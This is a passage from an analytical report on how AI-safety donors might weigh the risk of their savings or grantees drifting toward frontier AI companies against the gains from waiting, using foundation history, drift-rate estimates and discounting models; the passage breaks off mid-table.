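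It isn't clear that the Ford Foundation drifted from its donor's intent. One commentator called what happened "donor neglect" by Henry Ford II. Joel Fleishman, writing in HistPhil (2018), answers that if this were true, the donor's intent would never have been firmly established, so nobody could blame the foundation for departing from it. But he rejects the charge, because Henry Ford II appointed the committee that drafted the foundation's mission and had a dominant role in choosing its leaders. The Ford Foundation also credits him with overseeing its change from a local Detroit charity into an international one. The Capital Research Center replies that donor intent was a major reason for his resignation.

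Anyone calculating a historical rate of drift would have to decide whether to count the Ford Foundation as a failure. The same problem would arise if an AI-safety foundation's founding documents committed it only to helping AI go well, and its trustees later invested in a frontier company.

### The case for lasting foundations

Some friends of the Olin Foundation compared its plan to close to suicide. Most defenders of lasting foundations are more measured. In *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, Heather Higgins argues for limiting a foundation's life, while Michael Joyce thinks that legal, cultural and political pressure can keep a lasting foundation close to its mission. His argument is less persuasive for AI safety than for causes that many people follow closely, because few outsiders would notice a change of direction in AI safety or agree on whether it was bad.

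Longer-lived foundations also say that having no deadline is part of what makes them effective, according to an essay from Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation that chose to close. They say it lets them persist through setbacks and earn the trust of the people they work with. A. Lawrence Lowell, then president of Harvard, objected to Rosenwald that future generations might not be as generous. If AI-safety donors stopped giving after a scandal or a market crash, an existing endowment could keep the field going.

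Brody (1997) observes in *Charitable Endowments* that perpetual endowments have rarely caused much controversy over the past thousand years. Closing a foundation early has become fashionable, but *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* describes it as still far from the default. The fact that most donors choose permanence is weak evidence that drift is rare. Ascoli thinks most of these donors want to perpetuate their own name or their family's, which a foundation can do whatever it funds.

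The law also encourages saving. Galle (2016) explains in *Pay It Forward?* that American donors get their full tax deduction at once, even if the charity spends the money a century later, and that the charity pays little or no tax on its investment earnings in the meantime. Most foundations' agreements also let managers spend only a small share of the assets each year. In more than a dozen states, managers who spend more than about 7% in a year may have to show that they haven't neglected their duty to preserve the fund.

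Using records from more than 200,000 foundation-years, Galle finds that foundations earn about twice as much as earlier industry-funded studies had claimed, and that their wealth is growing more than three times as fast. He concludes that the law could require them to pay out considerably more. He argues that waiting moves money from a time when it is scarce to one when foundations will have plenty. He adds that it worsens the fit between the donor's goals and society's needs and gives up the chance to learn from early successes and failures. He accepts that a charity may sensibly save for a crisis, provided it is free to spend heavily when the crisis comes.

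A donor worried about capture needs this freedom too. Suppose the $100 million donor sets up a foundation that can spend no more than 7% of its assets each year. If it earns 5%, it will still have about $79 million after ten years of spending the maximum. If the trustees began to favor frontier companies in year three, the spending limit meant to protect her wishes would prevent her from emptying the fund before they got their way, and would leave most of the money under their control.

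### Rates for a calculation

These records support a wide range of yearly drift rates, and the right rate depends on who controls the money. The table matches rates to kinds of fund based on this report's judgment, not on any of the sources.

| Rate per year | Where it comes from | What it might fit | Lost within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Trammell's look at long-lived institutions | A foundation with a narrow written purpose | 5% |
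| 2% to 4% | Committed members of effective altruism | An account controlled by one committed donor | 18% to 34% |
| 10% | Less committed members, and Dickens's figure for individuals | An informal plan to give later | 65% |

The $100 million donor could start from the middle row and move toward the top if she writes down a precise purpose and chooses trustees who share it.

But these rates cover all kinds of drift, and a capture hazard could be lower or higher. It could be lower because most drift has nothing to do with AI. The people who left Savoie's sample were busy with jobs and families, and very few of them can have funded frontier models. If a tenth of the lost money went to capabilities work, a 3% rate of drift would mean a capture hazard of 0.3%.

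The rate of drift could be higher for AI-safety funds because AI companies stand to gain from attracting safety money and the people it has trained, and they can offer more as they become more valuable. Nobody stood to make a fortune when Savoie's friends lost interest in charity or when the Ford Foundation's staff moved to the left. Dickens's figure for institutions is an average over many centuries, during which few trustees can have faced a temptation that grew so quickly.

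The attrition data could also miss capture. 80,000 Hours generally didn't count people as having left the movement if they took a new job to do good, unless the choice seemed badly misguided. A safety researcher who joined a frontier company because she believed this would make AI safer could therefore have counted as still involved, as could a donor who moved his savings into the company's shares for the same reason.

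## How should the risk of capture enter the calculation?

To decide whether to wait, a donor has to weigh the yearly chance of capture against what she gains by waiting. Economists have models for the risk that savings are lost, but none seems to cover savings that do harm after they are lost. The rule below is therefore this report's own, though its parts are standard.

### What one more year of saving gains and costs

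The rule needs three quantities:

- r is the yearly return on savings, after inflation.
- h is the yearly capture hazard.
- k is the harm ratio, the harm a captured dollar does divided by the good a safety dollar would have done.

Assume to begin with that a safety dollar does the same amount of good in any year, however much else the field spends that year. A donor who starts the year with $100 and earns 7% gains $7 by waiting. If h is 5%, she also loses $5 on average. If captured money simply went to waste, she would still come out $2 ahead. But each captured dollar also undoes k dollars' worth of safety work, which costs her another $5 times k. Waiting one more year therefore pays only while

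r > h(1 + k)

With these numbers the two sides are equal at k = 0.4. (Earlier examples used a return of 5%, but a 5% hazard would then use up the whole gain before any harm entered. Bouchard's 7% leaves some room to see what k does.)

Over a wait of T years, $1 of savings comes to be worth, on average,

V(T) = e^((r − h)T) − k × h × [e^((r − h)T) − 1] / (r − h)

The first term is the money still safe after T years. The second is the total that capabilities work has captured by then, multiplied by k. After ten years at r = 7% and h = 5%, the donor has $1.22 left for safety for each dollar she started with, and has lost $0.55 to capture. Her original dollar is then worth $1.22 if k is 0, $1.00 if k is 0.4 (the same as if she had spent it at once), and $0.67 if k is 1. If k is above about 2.2, the ten-year plan does more harm than good on average, and destroying the money today would be better.

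V measures the harm at the moment of capture. A frontier company may invest the dollar in growth and keep earning on it for years, so k must also include that later harm.

Dividing r by 1 + k gives the highest hazard at which waiting still pays:

| Harm ratio k | Highest hazard if r = 5% | Highest hazard if r = 7% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10% | 14% |
| 0 | 5% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 3.6% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
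| 5 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The top row is for a donor who thinks a captured dollar does half as much good as a safety dollar, perhaps because she trusts the company that gets it. Two trustees who agree on every probability can disagree about when to spend because one of them thinks captured money does harm, which makes k negative. In the bottom row, even drift of 0.5% a year, the rate suggested above for a foundation with a narrow written purpose, would cancel out a 5% return if all the drift ended in capabilities work.

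Other reasons to save or spend belong on the left side of the rule. For instance, if there is a 2% chance each year that money becomes useless, a 7% return counts as 5%.

The rule also assumes that money is no longer at risk of capture once it is granted, which is reasonable if a year of research does its good in that year. But suppose that what matters is the number of safety researchers still working at some later date, and that capabilities work draws away granted money, and the people it pays, at a rate g per year. An early grant is then exposed to this loss for longer, and the rule becomes roughly r > (h − g)(1 + k). With h = 5%, g = 3% and k = 1, the right-hand side falls from 10% to 4%. The 7% return now exceeds it, so the donor should wait instead of spending.

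### A hazard that rises

Under the rule, the donor compares this year's return with this year's hazard. She can ignore later hazards because she can still spend next year, before she reaches them. With k = 0, r = 7% and a constant 5% hazard, she gains by waiting each year for ten years, even though the chance of capture over that period is 40%.

A rising hazard therefore gives her a deadline. In the earlier example, the hazard starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point a year. If r = 7% and k = 1, the highest tolerable hazard is 3.5%, and the hazard passes that level in the fourth year.

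| When she spends | Average value of $1 |
|---|---|
| Now | $1.00 |
| After 3 years | $1.10 |
| After 4 years | $1.08 |
| After 6 years | $0.99 |
| After 10 years | $0.50 |

She should save for three years and then spend. The timing doesn't have to be exact, since she would have to wait nearly three more years to lose what she gained in the first three. If she kept to her original ten-year plan, she would lose half the money's value.

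Looking only at this year can mislead her if the hazard is going to fall. Suppose a fight over who controls her foundation puts the hazard at 6% for two years, after which it drops to 1%. With k = 1, waiting fails the test in both years, and each dollar is worth $0.90 at the end of them. But eight more years at 1% bring it to $1.42. She should wait through the high-hazard years if she is confident that they will end.

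The person who applies the rule in year four may have drifted from the views the donor wants to protect. A trustee who has come to admire a frontier company will set k at zero or below, and the rule will then let him keep saving. The donor does better to work out the spending date now and write it down, while she still holds those views.

### How much to spend each year

This rule has her spend everything or nothing, because it assumes that the last dollar the field spends in a year does as much good as the first. In practice the best grants get funded first. Economists usually handle this with the Ramsey model, named after the same Frank Ramsey who objected to discounting later people's wellbeing. A funder starts with a fixed sum that earns a steady return, and looks for the spending schedule that does the most good over all future years. The model needs two more quantities:

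- d is the yearly discount rate.
- n measures how quickly extra spending within a year loses its value. If yearly spending doubles, the next dollar does half as much good when n = 1, about 35% as much when n = 1.5, and about 57% as much when n = 0.8.

Under the best plan, the funder can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. A dollar held for an extra year grows by r and then counts for d less. If r is larger than d, she should let her spending rise over time, until diminishing returns in the later years cancel the advantage of waiting. That happens when spending grows at (r − d)/n per year. A fund that spends a constant share s of its money each year grows at r − s. Setting these growth rates equal gives

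s = [d + (n − 1)r] / n

Both *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* and Trammell use this formula, with different symbols. With d = 2%, r = 7% and n = 1.5, the share is 3.7%, so the donor with $100 million would spend $3.7 million in the first year and about 3.3% more each year after that. When n is 1, the best share is d, regardless of the return.

When n and d are low, the formula can give zero or less. There is then no best plan because, as Trammell points out, spending more slowly is always better, but never spending is the worst choice.

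### Losing everything at once, or a little every year

Where the risk of capture belongs in this formula depends on whether the loss is complete or partial. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* includes only complete losses in d and treats partial ones as a lower return. If most of the trustees decide to invest the whole endowment in a frontier company, the loss is total capture, which raises d by h. If the foundation keeps its purpose but a twentieth of its money goes each year to projects that mainly help companies build stronger models, the loss is leakage, which lowers r by h.

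The average amount left for safety is the same in either case, but the best spending share differs. The table uses d = 2%, r = 7% and h = 5%. Its last column uses an extension of the model, explained below, that adds harm to leakage, with k = 1.

| n | No capture | Total capture | Leakage | Leakage, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75% | 7% | 2% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 3.7% | 7% | 2% | 5.3% |
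| 3 | 5.3% | 7% | 2% | 3.7% |

(The repeated 7% and 2% are an accident of the example, in which d and h happen to add up to r. With a 2% hazard and n = 1.5, the share would be 5% under total capture and 3% under leakage.)

The risk of total capture speeds up spending in every row. Next year's grants may never happen, however much the donor saves for them, so she moves money to earlier years, when she can still use it.

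Leakage gives the funder a reason to spend now, because a saved dollar shrinks before she can spend it. It also gives her a reason to save, because it leaves less money for later years, and a dollar does more good when money is short. When n is above 1, running short does enough harm that the second reason is stronger, so she should save more than she would without leakage. When n is below 1, running short matters less, and she should save less and spend more now.

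The same dividing line appears outside the Ramsey model. *Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (2022) studies households with risky incomes and investments, and finds that when income is small relative to wealth, the response depends on whether 1/n is above or below one. An endowed foundation is in much the same position, but the formula would be a poor guide for a young founder who expects most of her money to arrive later.

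Nobody seems to have estimated n for AI safety, so it is unclear whether it lies above or below 1. Dickens (2021), in *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, collects figures for the economy in general. Experts' estimates in one survey varied widely, with an average of 1.35 and a median of 1.0, and a separate review found that anything from 1 to 4 could be justified. Those figures describe how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. For safety grants, n depends on how quickly a year's good projects run out. It would be high if only a few teams could use the money well, and lower if new money could start new teams within the year.

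The standard formula leaves out harm, but one can add it. Suppose that a captured dollar always does k times as much harm as the last safety dollar spent at that time does good. Total capture then raises d by h(1 + k), as in the simple rule. Leakage still lowers r by h, but it also raises d by k × h, because saving money then causes ongoing harm. Leakage therefore favors faster spending whenever k is greater than n − 1. With n = 1.5, for example, k only has to exceed 0.5. The opposing effects of leakage therefore matter mostly to donors who think that captured money is nearly harmless or that good safety projects run out very fast.

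Diminishing returns also weaken the claim that only this year's hazard counts. When n = 1, the best plan divides the money among future years in proportion to the chance that spending in each year will still do good. With d = 2% and a steady 1% hazard of total capture, those chances add up to about 33, so the donor should spend about 3% of her fund per year. If the hazard instead rises by one percentage point a year, they add up to only about ten, and she should start at about 10%. A donor who meant to spread her money over decades should therefore spend faster today if she expects the hazard to rise, because the money she saves is less likely to do good later.

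Models differ in how strongly discount rates in the distant future should affect spending today. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* describes two reasonable models for a discount rate that falls over time. The share of funds to spend today is barely above the long-run share in one model and equals today's discount rate in the other.

### When zero is infinitely bad

Under the formula, a year with no spending is infinitely bad when n is 1 or more, as Trammell states in a footnote. A donor who took this literally would give up almost anything to avoid the smallest chance of total capture.

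Including total capture in d avoids the problem by leaving the years after the loss out of the sum. This makes sense for extinction, since nothing the donor does can improve those years, but less sense for capture, because the world still needs safety work after her fund is gone.

The trouble is easiest to see with a loss that is large but not complete. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that capabilities work takes some fraction of the fund in one go, and leave out any harm. With n = 1.5, the same model gives these shares:

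- If the fraction is half, the best share falls from 3.7% to 2.3%.
- If it is three quarters, the best share falls to 0.3%.
- Beyond about 77%, there is no best plan at all.
- If it is the whole fund, and the loss goes into d, the best share is 7%.

A sensible donor would not save more because she might lose three quarters of her money, yet spend faster because she might lose all of it. With n = 0.8 this switch does not occur, and the share she spends rises with the size of the possible loss, from 0.75% to 1.6% for a loss of half, 2.3% for three quarters and 7% for everything.

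In reply to a commenter, Dickens agreed that the infinite penalty was unrealistic, but said the model has a neat solution only with that penalty. He had tried a finite penalty and got about the same spending schedule, though he called that check very preliminary. A finite penalty seems right for AI safety, because the field's spending doesn't fall to zero when one donor's fund is lost. But the Ramsey formula assumes a single funder, or a group that acts as one.

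### Other people's money

Suppose ten donors each hold $10 million for AI safety and face a 5% annual hazard of total capture. Leaving returns aside, an average of 60% of the money is still safe after ten years. If the donors drift independently, the chance that all ten funds are gone by then is about 1 in 9,000, and the chance that between four and eight survive is about 90%. The field as a whole therefore faces something close to leakage, even though each donor faces total capture. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* describes splitting a fund as replacing a higher discount rate with a lower return, and judges this a good trade in most situations, though worse than removing the risk.

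If the donors drift together, the average is still 60%, but there is a 40% chance that the field loses everything. The simple rule gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only the average. Correlation matters when returns diminish, because the last surviving fund can then do an unusual amount of good.

AI-safety donors are probably closer to the second case, because a persuasive argument for investing in a frontier company would reach most of them in the same month.

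Donors also differ in how exposed they are to capture, which affects who should spend first. Suppose the field needs money now and again in ten years, and two donors have $50 million each. One keeps it in a personal account with a 5% annual hazard of capture, and the other keeps it in a foundation with a 0.5% hazard. At a 7% return, the account would provide about $61 million on average after ten years, and the foundation about $96 million. The donor with the personal account should therefore pay for today's work, and the foundation's money should be saved for later.

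This is the pattern Trammell finds for patient and impatient funders, if a higher risk of capture counts as impatience. In his model, the impatient funder knows that the patient one will pay later, so she spends faster than she would if both had to fix their plans at the same time. The patient funder then takes over earlier, and the field's total spending drops suddenly at that point. Donors who fear being captured later could similarly produce a burst of safety grants, followed by a period of low funding for those who remain.

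A donor too small to affect the field's total can use something close to the simple rule. She can ignore the exact share to spend and ask whether other donors are spending too slowly or too quickly, given the risks the whole field faces. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* concludes that in that case she should spend all her money or none of it.

### Afraid of one's successors

The calculations so far treat capture as an external event. One model, which began as a master's thesis in economics, instead considers people who anticipate their successors. A series of holders must make one irreversible decision, such as which institute to endow. Each holder can decide or leave the decision to the next one, who will know more about the world but have somewhat different values.

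In an invented example of what can go wrong, the donor's foundation will have three boards in turn, and the third must decide if the first two haven't. Each board gains 3 points for each term of delay, because people learn more in the meantime. It loses 2 points if the board that decides is one step away from it in values and 8 points if that board is two steps away, because the loss grows with the square of the distance.

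The second board would gain 3 − 2 = 1 point by leaving the decision to the third, so it would wait. The first board would also gain 1 point if the second decided. But the first board can see that the second would pass the decision on, and it would lose 2 points (6 − 8 = −2) if the third decided, so it decides at once.

The full model gives a similar result. When drift is mild, every holder wants to delegate one step further. This would delay the decision much longer than the early holders can accept, so some of them act first and forgo knowledge that would have benefited everyone. Later holders could in principle pay earlier ones to wait, but a foundation's first board has no way to collect payment from its third board.

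The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the loss grew in proportion to the distance instead of its square, the holders would either delegate all the way or decide immediately. The model also separates values from knowledge, which is hard to do in cases of capture. Epoch's director said he became more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more, but a donor who funded him because of that risk might have called the change value drift.

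A commenter who also works on the timing of giving replied that he had been simply adding the risk of drift to the discount rate. Suppose the rate is otherwise 2%, and each year there is a 3% chance that the heirs take the money and spend it on something worthless. The rate is then 5%, and waiting is right as long as the return and the value of learning together exceed that. (For capture, one would add 3% times 1 + k.) But he said he had learned from the model that if values are certain to change a little every year, it may be best to spend much sooner than if they will probably stay the same but might change completely. Small changes create a slippery slope because each year's holder decides afresh whether to wait, with slightly different values.

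OpenAI's move from nonprofit to commercial developer looks more like the slope, since it happened in steps over several years. A single vote by trustees to buy shares in a frontier company would be closer to the commenter's version. A donor who expects slow change should therefore be wary of simply adding a few percent to d.

Economists have studied a similar problem in individual self-control. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) models a person who has to do something once and is biased toward the present. If the task is unpleasant now, people who don't foresee their own weakness put it off, and foresight helps them. If it is pleasant now, people do it too soon, and foresight makes this worse, because someone who expects to give in later sees less point in waiting. Giving money away can be unpleasant or pleasant. Worrying about capture may help a donor who dreads choosing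 grants and keeps postponing it. But a donor who enjoys giving may use the same worry as an excuse to empty the fund before she has found anything good to pay for.

The three boards would not have this problem if the first could bind the second. The first board would be willing to wait if it could write into the foundation's deed that the second must spend the money during its term. A donor who can set an enforceable deadline has less reason to spend at once than one who must trust each successor to stop delegating.

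## Does the risk grow as AI becomes more lucrative?

AI companies have grown richer, a possibility raised in the earlier example of a hazard that rises every year. Anthropic's revenue went from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). This growth may make capture more likely, which raises h, but it may also make each captured dollar matter less to a company that already has billions, which lowers k.

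### What it costs to stay out

Economists have a theory of why anyone would choose to run a nonprofit, and it implies that the choice gets harder as the possible profits grow. In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) consider a founder who sells something whose quality a court can't check, such as child care. Once customers have paid, she can skimp on quality. If she owned a company she would keep every dollar she saved, but in a nonprofit she can only spend it on perks like better offices or shorter hours, which she values less than cash. So she skimps less, customers and donors trust her more, and even a selfish founder may choose nonprofit status to earn that trust.

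Suppose a dollar of perks is worth 60 cents to the founder. If the organization makes $1 million a year in profit, nonprofit status costs her $400,000, and the trust it earns may well be worth that. At $1 billion a year, it costs her $400 million. In the model, profits can rise because customers will pay more or because fixed costs fall. Neither makes the trust more valuable, so once profits are high enough, she would rather have a for-profit company.

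Glaeser and Shleifer add that nonprofit status reassures people only if the founder can't later convert the organization to a for-profit company and collect the profits. In 2001 they thought American law made this a fairly credible promise.

OpenAI roughly fits the theory, since its founders chose a nonprofit when it had nothing to sell and added a for-profit arm when large profits seemed possible. But they also needed billions of dollars for computing, which the model leaves out. The 2024 Interconnects essay *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* attributes most of the change at safety-minded AI companies to this need. It argues that the companies had to look normal to investors who could supply something like $100 billion, whatever their staff believed. For example, OpenAI had promised a safety team 20% of its computing power, and the essay argues that competition and rising costs made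 the promise impossible to keep.

The two explanations have different implications for a donor. If the need for capital was the main cause of capture, a safety-only institution is fairly safe, because it doesn't have to pay for training frontier models. If the prospect of profit was the main cause, any organization with something to sell is at risk. For example, frontier companies might pay a great deal for the tools of a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behavior.

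Nonprofits also have few defenses once the people in charge change their minds. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, points out that shareholders and the threat of a takeover constrain company managers, while the only check on a nonprofit's managers is a board that rarely answers to anyone outside. He expects many nonprofits to end up resembling workers' cooperatives, and thinks this is limited mainly by the need to compete in outside markets. A foundation living on its endowment doesn't face that competition. If its staff hope to work at a frontier company one day, that could affect its grants.

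### Pay

In 2025 Meta was offering top AI researchers up to $300 million over four years, and some could earn more than $100 million in the first year, according to Fortune (2025). Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on its main AI models, got a package worth $200 million over several years. But according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta's chief technology officer told employees that such offers were for a small number of leadership roles, and that $100 million was some people's total pay, not a signing bonus. Pang came from another technology company, so his case shows how much Meta will pay for talent but not that safety groups are losing people.

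Ordinary offers are more relevant to a safety researcher. Anthropic advertises base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior role, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Someone with those skills who earned $150,000 at a nonprofit would give up at least $170,000 a year in salary, plus any shares.

The shares may be worth much more than the salary. Anthropic's stock compensation expense rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026)). On June 30, 2026, outstanding stock options had a paper value of $98.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). That averages about $18.5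 million for each of the 5,300 people who worked there in September, but a new recruit can't expect anything like that, because people who joined early at low prices probably hold most of the value.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people move from safety-only institutions to frontier companies. Anthropic alone grew by about 4,400 employees between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If one in fifty came from a safety group, nearly 90 people would have moved, which is a lot for a small field, but the one-in-fifty figure is a guess. Some people also move the other way. Employees who have sold shares can afford to leave for a nonprofit, and in April 2026 Anthropic finished buying $4.66 billion of shares from current and former employees and other holders.

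High pay at AI companies is more likely to draw away people a donor has funded than to endanger the donor's savings. A researcher whose training the donor funded can take a job at Meta, but a trustee can't legally pay himself $200 million out of the endowment. So high pay mainly raises g, the capture rate for grants and the people they support. If g rises from 1% to 3% a year while h, the capture rate for savings, rises only from 3% to 4%, the gap between them narrows from 2 percentage points to 1, which weakens the case for spending early.

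### Coming to believe that building is safe

Trustees don't have to be greedy to favor a frontier company. If their friends work there and its shares have made other foundations rich, they may sincerely find the arguments for building AI carefully more persuasive than they otherwise would.

Anthropic's own leaders seem to have a similar worry. Fore describes reports that the company now asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate, posting anonymously, reported saying they "would not be happy". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has reportedly expressed concern about whether the company can retain employees who are committed to its mission when there is so much money to be made.

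These reports show that the concern exists, but not how often money changes people's beliefs about AI. Some people, including Anthropic's founders and early backers, argued for a careful company at the frontier in 2021, two years before Anthropic released a chatbot. They may have hoped to get rich, but they couldn't have been rationalizing wealth they already had from the company. A donor has more reason to suspect a trustee who first finds the argument convincing in 2026, after the shares have risen enormously.

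### What happens to nonprofits that earn more

Researchers have argued for decades about whether commercial income draws nonprofits away from their purpose. The economist Burton Weisbrod thought the danger was always present. In his 2004 *Stanford Social Innovation Review* article, "The Pitfalls of Profits", he reported that nonprofit hospitals relied more on bonuses to pay their chief executives as competition among hospitals grew. Bonuses usually depend on financial results, so he expected the hospitals' social goals to suffer, but he said it would take further research to find out.

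One of his examples resembles a frontier company funding a safety lab. In 1998 the drug company Novartis agreed to give the University of California, Berkeley $25 million for biotechnology research. In return, Novartis got seats on a committee that reviewed the research and the first right to bid on the plant biology department's discoveries, including some that taxpayers had funded. Outside scholars who studied the deal for two years found no evidence that it had tainted the research. But they found that it had bitterly divided the faculty, and they advised universities to avoid such agreements.

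Rebecca Tekula studied the tax forms of 700 social service organizations in New York County from 2000 to 2005. As their income from unrelated businesses rose, a smaller share of each donated dollar went to services, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Social Enterprises Linked to Poor Performance in Nonprofits*. The organizations put their profits back into the businesses and covered losses with money that could have helped clients. A safety group that started selling software to frontier companies could end up using donations to support its business in the same way.

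Larger surveys have found weaker effects. Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues (2025), in *More Easy to Serve Inc*, asked nonprofit executives in Belgium, Sweden and the United States whether their organizations sometimes favored people who were easy to help over those with more complex needs. About one in five agreed to some extent. Executives whose organizations had more commercial income agreed more, but an organization that earned all its income commercially would score only about one point higher on a nine-point scale than one that earned none. An organization facing the most competition for funding would also score about one point higher than one facing the least.

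Both results are correlations, based on what executives were willing to admit. Meyer's *Breaking Good?* (2025) reviews three decades of this research and finds that early case studies reached much gloomier conclusions than recent large surveys. In one survey of Belgian nonprofits, commercial income had no clear relationship with how much they did for their communities. In a survey of 521 Swiss nonprofits, those that planned strategically drifted less from their missions, perhaps because planning had forced them to state those missions clearly.

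These studies give a donor some reason to expect drift when money comes in, but they don't support the claim that the risk of capture rises steeply. Favoring easy clients is a much smaller change than moving from safety to capabilities work, though none of these nonprofits faced a temptation as large as AI shares.

A lack of money can create as much risk of capture as the prospect of profit. Glaeser and Shleifer mention that many nonprofit hospitals became for-profit when insurers were cutting into their income. A safety group short of money may be more willing to accept a frontier company's offer than one with several years of funding in reserve.

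### Why the chance of capture might fall

In 2017 OpenAI depended on gifts, and $30 million was enough to get Open Philanthropy a seat on its board. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). If the donor's trustees gave it the whole $100 million, its cash would grow by less than 0.1%. So a trustee who wants to help a careful company stay ahead can no longer make a good case that it needs the foundation's money.

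The same thing happens in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which donations fall by a dollar for each extra dollar that a nonprofit gets from elsewhere. Donors in the model give because their money changes how the organization behaves, and a gift changes less when the organization is already rich. A donor who hopes to influence a frontier company with a gift faces the same problem, even though the company isn't a nonprofit.

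This protects savings best against requests from the largest companies. A small new AI company may still want charitable money, and trustees could buy shares for the return whether or not the company needs the cash.

Donors can also learn from past cases. Someone who has read the OpenAI court documents knows to put conditions in writing and to act quickly if a grantee starts to change. A foundation can bar its trustees from owning AI shares. But nobody has measured whether donors are now more careful, and some may take the opposite lesson from the OpenAI Foundation's wealth.

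The annual risk of capture for cash in an account could rise or fall as AI becomes more lucrative. Larger gains make it more tempting to invest the cash in AI, but giving money to AI companies is harder to justify when they are already rich. The evidence doesn't support the claim that the risk rises by a full percentage point every year, though it can't rule that out.

### How much harm does a captured dollar do?

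The harm ratio is easier to estimate, at least for cash, under two strong assumptions. The first is that each doubling of safety spending does the same amount of good, and each doubling of capabilities spending the same amount of harm, so the effects are proportional to the logarithm of the budget. The second is that doubling capabilities spending does as much harm as doubling safety spending does good.

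If the yearly safety budget is S, its total good is then A × ln(S), and one more dollar does A/S of good. If the capabilities budget is C, its harm is B × ln(C), and one more dollar does B/C of harm. The harm ratio is therefore

k = (B/C) / (A/S) = (B/A) × (S/C)

With A and B equal, k is simply S/C, the safety budget divided by the capabilities budget.

Coefficient Giving made about $140 million in technical safety grants in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Dividing the first figure by the second gives a k of about 0.0002. If capabilities work captured the donor's whole $100 million, which the four companies would spend in a little over an hour, the extra harm would equal losing another $20,000 of safety grants.

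These budgets leave out safety research funded by other donors and the companies themselves, and they overstate capabilities spending because much of the capital spending goes on data centers that serve ordinary customers. But even with $1 billion for safety and only $100 billion for capabilities, k would be 0.01.

The same method gives a much higher figure for OpenAI's first years, when donations came to about $27 million a year if spread over five years. The safety budget of $20 million a year is a guess, based on Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year to OpenAI being much larger than any of its other grants on AI risk. If only OpenAI's budget matters, k is about 0.7. But Google and others were also building AI, and if they spent ten times as much as OpenAI, k falls to about 0.07.

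| Case | Safety budget per year | Capabilities budget per year | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first years, OpenAI alone | $20 million (a guess) | $27 million | 0.7 |
| The same, with rivals spending ten times as much | $20 million (a guess) | $297 million | 0.07 |
| Capabilities spending 250 times safety spending, the defenders' figure | – | – | 0.004 |
| Grants in 2025, capital spending planned for 2026 | $140 million | $725 billion | 0.0002 |

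A donor may reject the assumption that the two doublings matter equally. If she thinks doubling capabilities spending does ten times as much harm as doubling safety spending does good, today's k rises to 0.002. For k to return to 1, the harm would have to be about 5,000 times the good.

The ratio could also rise again if safety became well funded. With $10 billion a year for safety and $1 trillion for capabilities, k would be 0.01. It would rise because the safety dollar lost to capture would have done less good, even though a captured dollar would do no more harm than before.

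### What the budgets leave out

This estimate treats capture as a transfer of cash, but people, credibility and control may be worth far more to a frontier company than their price.

Suppose a donor spends $40,000 training a safety researcher, who later becomes so skilled that a company pays $200 million for her work on capabilities. Her work is then worth 5,000 times as much to the company as the donor spent, and multiplying that by 0.0002 gives a k of about 1. Hardly anyone gets such an offer, though, and for someone worth $4 million to the company, k would be only 0.02. Both estimates use pay to measure what a person adds, which could be badly wrong for a researcher with an idea that no one else has had.

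Credibility is harder to value in dollars. In 1997 the American Medical Association agreed to endorse heating pads and humidifiers made by the appliance company Sunbeam, hoping to earn millions of dollars. Weisbrod recounts that more than 2,700 members resigned in protest, and that the association paid more than $10 million to settle a lawsuit after the deal collapsed. If a respected safety group endorsed a frontier company, the endorsement might help the company recruit staff or persuade legislators not to regulate it, and the group's budget would be a poor measure of the resulting harm.

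Control may be the most valuable part of owning an AI company. Anthropic plans to give a single share to a company owned by its seven founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to go public. The share will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, but no right to profits. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the directors through another class of stock that also carries no right to profits. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), any four founders can decide an ordinary issue, and each can keep their vote after selling or giving away 98% of the stock they held when Anthropic went public.

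The trustees' powers carry no claim on profits, but they help decide how a company with $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases behaves. If safety donors had helped put a trustee in place and he came to agree with management about everything, the field would have lost a great deal, even though it lost no money. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is much of a safeguard, because the founders and employees together can overrule it.

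Capture of people or influence could dominate the average k even if it is a small share of the total. If 95% of what capabilities work captured was cash with a k near zero, and 5% was people or influence with a k of 20, the average k would be about 1. But capturing money in a savings account would yield almost only cash. The higher figures apply mainly to grants that train people or buy influence, and to savings that come with votes in a company.

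### Putting the two together

The rule compares the return on savings with h(1 + k). For the $100 million donor, the table uses the earlier formula to show the average value of waiting ten years at a 5% return, compared with $100 million for spending now.

| Capture hazard | k = 1 | k near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $137 million | $149 million |
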